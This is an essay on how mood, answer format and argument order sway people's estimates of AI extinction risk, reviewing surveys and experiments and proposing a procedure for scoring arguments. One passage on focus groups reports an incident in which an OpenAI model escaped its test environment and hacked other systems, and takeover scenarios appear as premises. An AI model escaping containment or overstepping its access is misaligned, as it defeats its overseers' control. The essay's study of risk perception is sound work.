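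The largest poll also included a control text. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising P(doom) but third from top in how compelling people found it, perhaps because they thought it was a good argument about music. With 11 texts and 500 people, each text had only about 45 readers, so chance could also have moved it several places in the rankings.

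Asking people how compelling they found an argument seems to be a poor way to measure either its quality or its persuasiveness. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Quality and effect were somewhat related, though. The arguments that Grace and Young thought weakest, such as those about black boxes and large impacts, were among the least effective at raising estimates.

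The argument from expert opinion was the least effective. As a commenter pointed out, it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants' average estimate was 24%. This plausibly explains the result, since someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to become less worried.

The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. People changed their estimates more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. They gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If our reader typed a number on Sunday and picked a range from a list on Thursday, part of her 18-point gap could come from the format rather than her mood.

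### A vivid scenario and a news article

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. One was an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. Another, meant as a neutral baseline, was a *WIRED* news article about AI that did not mention extinction. The other two were a summary of AI risk by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an older essay by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies.

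Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to show that the texts caused this. Field also couldn't distinguish the effect of the vivid scenario from that of the news article.

Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled views that are hard to shift. That may be true, but the study was too small to show it. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. In earlier experiments, induced fear had an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the vivid scenario raised concern by that much more than the news article, a comparison between groups of 22 would detect the difference only about one time in six.

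The 24 people who stopped could also have skewed the results. If a dramatic text made sceptics give up in irritation, that text would seem more persuasive than it was. At least one person who finished was irritated, and complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

A larger version of the study still wouldn't isolate the effect of emotion, because the scenario and the article differed in almost everything else. For example, only the scenario contained an argument for expecting very capable AI soon. If the scenario had caused more concern, the reason might have been its claims rather than its vividness. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their study of fallacies by rewriting the same arguments in more emotional language.

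Such effects are also hard to detect in experts who already have firm opinions. Participants did distinguish between the four extracts, rating Russell's the most convincing, but this had little visible effect on what they believed.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience responded. Soares first argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

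About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely without outside interference. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

The average is a better guide than the median to how far people moved. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%. But people chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median had to jump 20 points as soon as it crossed from the 40–60% range into the next one.

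The results varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. In Alexander's experiment, people with only a little familiarity with the topic also had a slightly larger than average increase in concern after reading, 0.8 points compared with 0.5, though he didn't consider the difference meaningful.

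All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end of the evening the people less familiar with the subject were more worried than the others. If the more familiar people changed their estimates less because they had already taken the arguments into account, they should have started with higher estimates.

Newcomers may have heard a strong case for danger and only some of the objections, in which case they would become less worried as they learned more. That would be a primacy effect only if their estimates stayed too high after they had heard the other objections. The event's title may also have attracted newcomers who were unusually ready to agree. Finally, the survey asked about prior familiarity only at the end, so people who had just heard several striking new arguments might have concluded that they had known very little before.

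People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares suggest this shows they were genuinely updating their beliefs. But a feeling that follows an argument can also make people more confident in their thoughts about it, as Petty and Briñol explain, and sitting in a room full of people who seem to agree might do the same.

No comparison group attended a different talk, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to report more concern, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker co-wrote the study and had an obvious interest in the result. The experts' small decline came from two people.

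Everyone heard the arguments in the same order. Soares spoke first, which could have produced a primacy effect, but he could also answer the objections and the audience's questions, so he probably did much of the talking at the end too. The Harvard study is hard to compare with AI Impacts' first poll, where the objections came last and estimates fell, because the two had different audiences, arguments and formats, and the case for danger also got much more time at Harvard.

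### Near misses

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory showed articles or videos about AI risk to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by nearly five points more than articles did. This may be because the videos were more emotional, but they also had different speakers and content. The study also had no control group.

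Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, show a better way to separate wording from content. They prepared two versions of the same articles. One described AI systems in human terms, such as "think", and the other avoided such terms, for example by referring to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views of AI, including whether humans might lose control of it.

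Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially. A single reading session can therefore change people's minds, so inattention alone doesn't explain the weak effect of wording. But Hou and colleagues had no calmer version of the Doomsday packet, so we can't tell whether its alarming language or its alarming claims had the effect.

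*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the largest study in this area, reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about current problems. According to Neuroscience News, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination. The experiments varied the subject of the headlines, but not the order of opposing arguments or the readers' mood.

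PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes an experiment in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned some of their 402 participants to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes immediately before answering questions about P(doom). A pleasant or frustrating conversation might alter participants' moods, but it would also teach them something about what AI can do, so even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show that mood affected their answers.

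Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigns about AI risk start with present problems such as job losses, then describe a recent incident, then introduce catastrophic risks, and finally propose regulation. This advice comes from two rounds of focus groups. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and people took catastrophic risks more seriously.

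The sequence may be a good one, but this comparison doesn't show that, because the content changed between the rounds. It does show how hard it is to separate emotion from evidence in practice. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it. They also learned that an AI system had done something they thought happened only in films, which is a reason to raise a risk estimate whether or not it is horrifying.

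### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would randomly assign both mood and order, and give everyone the same arguments. It could work as follows:

1. Participants estimate P(doom) among several unrelated forecasts, so that the question doesn't stand out. Alexander's results suggest that this baseline estimate would do little harm.
2. In what appears to be a separate study, they watch or read something frightening, cheerful or neutral that has nothing to do with technology.
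3. They read one essay arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and one arguing that it isn't, in random order. A random half of them give an interim rating between the two.
4. They estimate P(doom) again, using the same answer format, and then rate the main premises of each essay.
5. A month later, they give a final estimate.

A comparison group would go through the same steps but read two essays on an unrelated subject. This would show whether mood changes people's estimates even when they have read no new arguments about AI risk.

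The essays need to make sense in either order. Grace and Young's counterarguments wouldn't work, because the objection about corporations means little to someone who hasn't read the argument it answers. The essays should also be similar in length and strength, and there should be at least two pairs, since a result from a single pair might reflect a quirk of one essay. A short comprehension test, like the one Hou and colleagues used, would identify people who hadn't read the essays, but the researchers should check that it doesn't exclude more people in one mood than in another.

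Choosing a mood induction is harder. Film clips are convenient, but they had a small average effect in the studies that Wake and colleagues combined. Masters et al. compared a standard method of inducing fear alone with a more natural one, which used a real event to produce a mixture of negative emotions. The natural method is closer to our reader's bad week, but the standard one would make it easier to tell which emotion was responsible. The researchers should test how well their chosen method works in a separate group, because asking participants in the main study about their mood could prompt them to correct for it.

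The experiment would need about 700 people in each of the three moods, or 2,100 in total, not counting the comparison group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. That is half the average effect of induced fear and, with the spread of opinion assumed earlier, enough to move an estimate from 10% to about 12%. Testing whether mood changes the order effect by 0.15 standard deviations would take four times as many people, about 8,400.

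With baseline estimates, the researchers would need fewer people, because they could compare people who started with similar views. If baseline and final estimates had a correlation of 0.7, about half as many people would be enough. The correlation might well be higher, since 65% of people in AI Impacts' largest poll didn't change their estimates.

The table shows how the researchers could interpret some of the possible results.

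| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mood changes estimates equally, whichever essays people read | Mood affects estimates of danger directly |
| Mood changes estimates only among people who read about AI | Mood affects how people weigh the arguments |
| Final estimates depend on order in every group | People give too much weight to the first or the last essay |
| Order matters only for people who gave an interim rating | The rating creates or strengthens the order effect |
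| Order matters at first but not a month later | The order effect fades as people forget the essays |

Finding no difference would also be informative, provided that the mood induction had worked and the essays had changed people's minds. If each essay on its own changed estimates by ten points, but reversing their order made a difference of less than one point, a group leader could worry less about who speaks first. If neither essay changed anyone's estimate, as may have happened with Field's experts, we would learn almost nothing about order.

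## How to score an argument separately from how it feels

Nobody has run that experiment, so our reader still has to judge AI risk arguments in whatever mood she happens to be in. She can use a procedure with five steps for a single reading:

1. Note her mood and what probably caused it.
2. Decide whether to write down a baseline estimate.
3. Restate the argument as a list of premises in neutral words.
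4. Score each premise, and the step to the conclusion, before asking whether she agrees.
5. Ask whether the same reasoning would satisfy her if it ended somewhere else.

The evidence is best for the last step and mixed for the first. The fourth is harder than it looks, because people's beliefs affect how they rate an argument even when they try to rate only its quality. If a mood affects how someone judges every premise, splitting the argument into premises doesn't remove that effect and can make it larger.

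### Step 1: Note the mood and its cause

Before reading an argument, the reader writes down her mood and its likely cause, such as "gloomy, probably because of work". If people mistake their moods for reactions to whatever they are judging, finding the real cause should correct the mistake.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this idea in two experiments, with 61 and 84 participants, reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They later described their method in *Mood as Information* (2003). In the first experiment, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, wrote about a happy or sad event in their lives, and then rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole. The experimenters had told some of them that the room made people feel tense and depressed, and others that it made people feel elated.

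Students who had just recalled a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, unless they could blame the room for their mood. The memory alone can't have lowered their ratings, because the students who could blame the room had recalled a sad event too. The ratings depended on whether students took the feeling to be about their lives.

In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned students on sunny and rainy days. Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked, as an aside, how the weather was. In both experiments, pointing out a cause of the mood changed the effect of bad moods but not of good ones. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people feel more need to explain a bad mood than a good one. So a cheerful reader has less reason to expect this step to help.

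The weather result has not held up well. The original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that this is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. In an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, the weather had almost no effect. Lucas (2018) reports in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that a study of almost a million Americans found no effect.

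Lucas also describes nine attempts to replicate the effect of mood on life satisfaction, with five to ten times as many participants as the original studies. The average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. The original studies had about 11 people per group, so they could only detect very large effects.

These studies tested whether mood or weather changes people's answers, but not whether the change goes away when people notice its cause. If there was little or no effect, though, the 1983 experiments are also poor evidence that noticing the cause helps. Simonsohn adds that the failures don't refute the general theory, and weather may be a weak way of changing people's moods. People know far more about their own lives than about the future of AI, so mood may influence their P(doom) more than it influences how they rate their lives, though nobody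 has tested this.

*The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* provides better evidence for the remedy, from two experiments on anxiety and risk-taking. People were more cautious when they were anxious about something unrelated to the decision, mainly if they were poor at working out what had caused their emotions. When the researchers told these people where their anxiety came from, the extra caution disappeared. The experiments are closer to our reader's situation, although they measured choices, not estimates of probability.

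It may also help to name the emotion precisely. *Morality in high definition* (Cameron, Payne and Doris, 2013) reports two experiments in which disgust from an unrelated source led to stronger moral judgements among people who were unskilled at telling their emotions apart, but not among skilled people. However, *Relevance of Emotions in Morality* (Heffner and Cameron, 2013), a student project that used only a few test items, found no such difference. The effect of disgust is itself in dispute. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, notes that several published attempts to replicate the effect have failed.

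Naming an emotion can also backfire. Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, describe an earlier study by Nook and colleagues in which people who named their emotion first were less successful at reinterpreting unpleasant pictures in a less upsetting way. Nook and colleagues suggested that the name had "crystallised" the first interpretation. Ariely and colleagues suspected that the harm might be temporary, but even temporary harm could affect our reader, who will score an argument within the hour. If she writes "afraid of AI", she may have assumed that AI is the cause of her fear before checking whether it is.

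She could also identify the wrong cause. If an argument frightens her and she blames the rain, she may dismiss a reaction to something real. She may also blame the argument for a mood it didn't cause. Schwarz and Clore found that a bad mood had more influence when people felt it despite something that should have cheered them up. A reader who has slept well and is sitting in the sun may conclude that her dread can only come from the argument, when it actually comes from a phone call that morning.

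Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into general irritation, because the person no longer connects the feeling with its source. So she should think back over the whole day, write down two possible causes of her mood if she can, and treat both as guesses.

### Step 2: Decide whether to write a baseline estimate

A reader who writes down her estimate of the risk before reading an argument can see afterwards how much it changed. Without this baseline, she might finish a frightening essay, put the risk at 30%, and believe she had thought so all along. With a baseline, though, she might stay too close to her first number because she wrote it down, or move away from it to prove she has an open mind.

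The little evidence there is suggests that the danger is small, since rating their concern beforehand made little difference to the readers of Alexander's four essays. The homeopathy experiments suggested that pausing for another rating partway through is riskier.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Lucas describes Angus Deaton's finding that people reported lower life satisfaction when a survey had just asked them about politics. The drop disappeared when one question in between turned their attention back to their own lives. A reader who has just looked at the news could do something similar by describing her plans for the week before she estimates P(doom).

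Even a good baseline doesn't show that the argument caused the change. In one study that Lucas reports, people rated their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of an hour-long interview, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.62. The questions in between seemed to explain little of the difference. Our reader moved from 12% to 30%. If estimates of P(doom) were as unstable as those ratings and had the spread assumed earlier (1.5 in log-odds), more than a third of people would change their answers by at least that much, in one direction or the other, even if their average view stayed the same.

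Estimates may well be more stable than that over a few minutes. In AI Impacts' largest poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading an argument, though some may just have remembered their first answer. Either way, our reader can't conclude much from a change of a few points.

Most readers should write down a baseline estimate in the answer format they will use later, then put it out of sight. Someone who has never thought about the question could write a range instead, such as 1% to 40%, because a precise number would be almost arbitrary and she might still feel some need to defend it.

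### Step 3: Restate the argument in neutral words

The study of rewritten arguments found that emotional wording makes fallacies harder to identify, so she should score a plain version of the argument. The table shows how the argument from competent non-aligned agents might read in an alarming essay, a dismissive essay, and a plain version.

| Alarming | Dismissive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are racing to unleash AI agents. | Tech bosses dream of software with a will of its own. | People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. |
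| Nobody has a clue how to make them care about us. | Engineers will apparently forget to tell them to be nice. | The most capable of these systems will have goals that conflict with human welfare. |
| They will crush any resistance. | A chatbot will somehow seize power. | These systems will gain enough power to achieve their goals. |
| Humanity is finished. | Then the robots win, as in the films. | They will control most of the future and permanently disempower or kill people. |

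The middle column needs rewriting as much as the first, because a sneering tone can hide a missing reason just as well as a threatening one. The reader can check whether her version is fair by asking whether the people who wrote the alarming and dismissive essays would both accept it.

Putting each statement on its own line may also expose contradictions that readers miss in continuous prose. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans to rate short political arguments. Some arguments had a statement against their own conclusion between two statements in favour. One argument for legal abortion, for example, included the claim that abortion makes human lives seem disposable. Participants rated such arguments below good ones but above arguments that relied on a famous person's endorsement. The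 study did not test whether a numbered list would have made the contradiction easier to notice.

This step fails if the neutral version changes the argument. In the second premise, AI Impacts writes that humans "won't figure out" how to make systems with acceptable goals. That could mean nobody will find a method, or that somebody will find one but a careless developer won't use it. The neutral version above covers both. A reader should choose a meaning before scoring the premise, because someone with only the first in mind might score it at 30%, while someone who includes careless developers might score it at 70%.

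A restatement can also be too mild. If she replaces "kill people" with "produce suboptimal outcomes", she removes the claim about people dying along with the emotion. She should also write down the author's assumptions. For example, if she leaves out the assumption that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the danger, she will score a stronger claim than the one AI Impacts makes.

### Step 4: Score the support before asking whether she agrees

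Three experiments on prior beliefs by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*, show how hard it is to score an argument separately from how it feels. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes them. Participants said how strongly they believed political claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated arguments about them. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

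Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues put this ratio at about 2.5 for the original experiment.

These ratios depend on how far apart people's beliefs are. In a conference paper on whether memory explains the effect of belief, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 112 people. On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each extra point of belief, on a seven-point scale, raised the rating by 0.20. People who thought a claim extremely true therefore rated an argument for it 1.2 points higher than people who thought it extremely false, nearly twice the effect of quality. Belief mattered more than quality only when two people's beliefs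 differed by more than 3.4 points. Agreement is therefore a more serious problem for committed readers than for those who only lean one way.

The instructions in this experiment asked people to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, so telling yourself to judge only an argument's quality isn't enough. Rating the argument before stating your belief doesn't seem to be enough either. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before anyone asked what they believed. This order made no visible difference, presumably because people already had their beliefs whether or not anyone asked about them.

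Our reader will be more specific than these participants were, writing down the best reason to believe each premise and the best reason to doubt it before scoring it. For the last step, she supposes that all the premises are true and estimates how likely the conclusion would be. Someone who thinks that developers will almost certainly give AI systems acceptable goals can still make this estimate, because it doesn't depend on whether she is right about developers. These refinements are sensible, but the experiments didn't test them.

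She can also compare arguments that share a conclusion. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found no sign that belief affected ratings of good arguments more than ratings of inconsistent ones. If agreeing with the conclusion raises both ratings by about the same amount, the effect should cancel out when she ranks them. AI Impacts also lists an argument from "large impacts", which is that AI will have very large effects on society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. One objection it lists is that electricity production also has very large effects, and nobody considers it an existential risk for that reason. A reader who expects catastrophe might rate this argument and the one about competent agents too high, and a reader who doesn't might rate both too low, but they could still agree on which is better.

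Prior beliefs can reasonably affect how good an argument seems, and they should do so under a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford that Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite. An engineer who knows that a premise about training is false should give that premise a lower score. She can separate this knowledge from her general agreement or disagreement by writing it next to the premise as her reason. If she can't give a reason, her score probably comes from her view of the conclusion.

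### Four scores and a mood

Suppose our reader turns her scores into probabilities. Each one has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, so that she can multiply them to get the probability of the whole sequence. The first column of numbers in the table shows her unbiased judgement. The others show what happens if gloom adds 0.1 to every answer or good cheer subtracts 0.1.

| Step, given all the steps above it | Unbiased | Gloomy | Cheerful |
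|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI systems that pursue goals on their own | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The most capable systems' goals conflict with human welfare | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| These systems gain enough power to achieve their goals | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| They control most of the future, with catastrophic results | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All four steps | 17% | 30% | 8% |

Each score looks reasonable on its own, but the gloomy total is more than three times the cheerful one. Splitting an argument into steps helps when the errors in the scores are unrelated to each other. If she had scored any two steps 0.1 too high and the other two 0.1 too low, the total would have been between 14% and 18%. When a mood pushes all four scores in the same direction, the errors don't cancel.

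Mood may even distort the total more than it would distort a single estimate. The typical effect of fear worked out earlier, 0.45 in log-odds, would raise one overall estimate of 17% to 24%. If fear shifted each of the four answers by that much, the total would rise to 29%. We don't know whether mood affects small questions as strongly as big ones, and it may affect a technical question about training less. But in Alexander's experiment, estimates for four of the five separate steps rose after people had read an essay, so she shouldn't assume that mood doesn't affect her premises.

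The breakdown is still useful because it shows where her estimate comes from. If she wrote "0.9" next to the first step and can't say why it isn't 0.8, she has found something to check. To detect a mood that affected every step, she would need to score the argument again on another day.

### The dispute over multiplying stages

Some people think this kind of multiplication is biased. The best-known example of it in the debate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, including that people will be able to build advanced agents, that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and that some agents will seize power on a scale that disempowers humanity. He gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%.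 He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares objected that the format had pushed the number down. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the general problem the "multiple stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of winning came to about 2%, but he won. Anyone who lists enough stages and is reluctant to put any of them close to 100% can make almost anything look unlikely, since even ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

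One mistake people can make here is to forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of the last three steps has a probability of 0.9, and if it isn't, each has a probability of 0.3. Taken alone, each step has a probability of 0.6, and multiplying the three gives 22%. But the right answer is 38%, because if one step happens, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the next step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.84.

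A list of stages also describes only one route to catastrophe. Our reader's 17% is the probability of catastrophe through competent agents with bad goals, but her P(doom) should also include other routes, such as people using AI to build terrible weapons. If these other routes had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the first, her total would be 21%.

Soares goes further and argues that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Splitting the route to survival into stages raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it. If a good outcome needs four successes, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before, its chance is 41%, which leaves 59% for everything else. The same reader could therefore get 17% from a list of what has to go wrong and 59% from a list of what has to go right.

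Multiplying the probabilities still gives the correct answer, however many stages there are, if they are properly conditional and the other routes to the outcome are included. Whether catastrophe or survival needs the longer run of events is a question about AI, and naming a fallacy can't settle it. Someone who accepts or rejects every low estimate because it came from several stages has stopped examining the premises.

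Both sides have a point, so our reader should estimate the risk both ways. She should write a short list of what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe and another of what would have to go right for a good outcome, then multiply the probabilities in each list. If the first list gives 17% for catastrophe and the second gives 41% for a good outcome, 42% is unaccounted for. Some of it may belong to other routes to catastrophe, or to ways of surviving that her second list left out. If she can't say where the rest belongs, her number depends heavily on the format, and she should report a wide range.

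She also shouldn't hope that the two biases will cancel. Gloom might raise her product and a long list of stages might lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

### Step 5: Consider the opposite

The last step comes from an experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People in this situation usually find more faults in the study they dislike and end up with more extreme views than before. Participants avoided this when they were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to prevent it.

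The second instruction probably worked better because it gave people something to do. Most people who judge evidence unfairly think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair doesn't change how they read it.

For each topic in their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann arranged essentially the same sentences in two orders, one ending with a left-wing conclusion and the other with a right-wing one. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave the higher rating to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. If they had asked the question and imagined the other ending, they might have noticed that the text supported neither conclusion.

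An argument about AI is harder to reverse than a study, because it has no result to swap while the method stays the same. One way is to reverse a single premise. Our reader may have given the second premise a high score because nobody has yet shown how to give a very capable system acceptable goals. She can ask whether she would also accept that AI is safe because nobody has yet shown that developers will fail. If not, she is treating a lack of proof as evidence only when it suggests danger. A calm reader might do the opposite and dismiss the argument because earlier fears about technology were exaggerated. She could ask whether a list of earlier reassurances that proved false would persuade her to worry.

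She can also apply the same reasoning to something other than AI, as the objection about corporations does. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and competition selects the most capable ones. If this reasoning shows that AI systems will take control of the future, why haven't corporations done so?

In the comments on AI Impacts' page, one reader replied that some corporations could well threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check, citing, for example, companies that kept selling leaded petrol despite signs that it was dangerous. Another asked what keeping a corporation in check means, and whether the same methods would work on AI. The first reader hoped so, but said that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford teams of accountants to find loopholes. An organisation with general AI might find them much faster.

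This exchange turns the third premise into the question of whether laws, markets and rival systems would restrain capable AI agents as well as they restrain companies. That is more useful than a general feeling that the comparison with corporations is silly or devastating.

Considering the opposite can also backfire if the reader looks for too many reasons, and two or three good ones are enough. A reader who tries to think of ten reasons for the other side may run out after three and decide that the other side is weak. Schwarz and Clore note that people who try to recall many examples of their own assertive behaviour often find it difficult, and that the difficulty can make them think they are less assertive.

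A different answer isn't always a sign of bias, either. It is reasonable to check a study more carefully when it contradicts a hundred others than when it agrees with them. So if the reversed argument doesn't satisfy her, she shouldn't automatically lower her score for the original. She should look for the fact that separates the two cases and write it next to the premise it affects. If the comparison with corporations convinces her that she had overlooked existing restraints, she might lower the third score from 0.6 to 0.5, and the total would fall from 17% to 14%. If it convinces her that AI agents would evade those restraints, she might raise the score to 0.7, and the total would rise to 20%.

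## How to read again in another mood and another order

Our reader can follow all five steps carefully and still be misled by a mood she hasn't noticed. If gloom adds a little to every score, no single score looks wrong. A second reading on another day can help even if she never notices the mood. If she is gloomy the first time and cheerful the second, averaging her two estimates partly cancels the errors.

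Studies of repeated guesses suggest that a reader can improve her estimate a little by rereading and estimating again, but another person's estimate usually helps more than a second one of her own. Rereading is also a poor way to find out why her estimate changed. She might have to read the same two essays 20 times to learn how much of the difference between her estimates comes from mood.

### How much a second guess helps

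In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment after publishing their plan. They had 471 students guess again immediately and 140 after three weeks. The table shows how much averaging reduced the mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily.

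| Experiment | Time between guesses | Reduction compared with first guess | Reduction compared with second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 8% | 20% |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 18% | 27% |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 8% | 12% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 10% | 21% |

Averaging helped every time, but a 10% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 5%. The evidence on delay is mixed. In the original experiment, waiting significantly increased the gain from averaging over the first guess but not over the second, and in the replication the result was reversed. Second guesses were also less accurate than first guesses in both experiments, so our reader shouldn't replace Sunday's estimate with Thursday's just because it is newer.

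A much larger test comes from three competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors guessed how many small objects filled a giant champagne glass and the closest guesses won a share of €100,000. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), van Dolder and van den Assem analysed about 1.2 million guesses. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% if they made both at the same time, and by about 30% if they made them more than five weeks apart. These figures compare the average with a typical single guess, not with the first one. People also chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't.

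Guesses made close together tend to share the same mistakes. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the temporary part of this shared error halves about every eight days. At that rate, a quarter of the temporary part is left after 16 days and a sixteenth after 32. Nobody has estimated the rate for judgements of arguments, but this estimate suggests leaving weeks rather than days between readings.

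### What averaging can't remove

An estimate can contain an error that people in general make, an error that this person makes every time, and an error that comes and goes. For the average of t estimates by one person, the expected squared error is:

general error² + variance of personal errors + (variance of passing errors ÷ t)

More readings reduce only passing errors, such as those caused by a bad week or by a reading order that changes from one session to the next. They don't reduce personal errors, such as those caused by a lifelong gloomy outlook or a misunderstanding of how developers train AI systems, because the reader brings these to every session.

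In the casino data, personal errors had about twice the variance of passing ones. Leaving aside the general error, suppose that a single guess has an expected squared error of 3 units, 2 of them personal and 1 passing. Averaging four guesses by the same person reduces this to 2.25, and more guesses from that person can't bring it below 2. Averaging guesses by two different people reduces it to 1.5. Long gaps between guesses improve one person's average, but even then van Dolder and van den Assem found that averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one person would be no more accurate than averaging one guess each from about two people.

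Other people's estimates also help when the question is about a probability. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) found in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* that averaging the estimates of as few as two to six people could improve them substantially.

The casino could check guesses because it knew how many objects were in the glass, but nobody can check a P(doom) this way. Averaging can make our reader's estimate less dependent on the day she made it, but it can't show that the estimate is right.

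### Arguing against the first estimate

A reader who can't wait three weeks might try to get a more independent second estimate by deliberately thinking differently. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. About half then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and answer again. The others guessed again without these instructions.

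Averaging each student's two answers improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for students who argued against themselves and by 0.3 points for the others. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's improved it by 7.1 points. About a quarter of the students who argued against themselves ended up less accurate.

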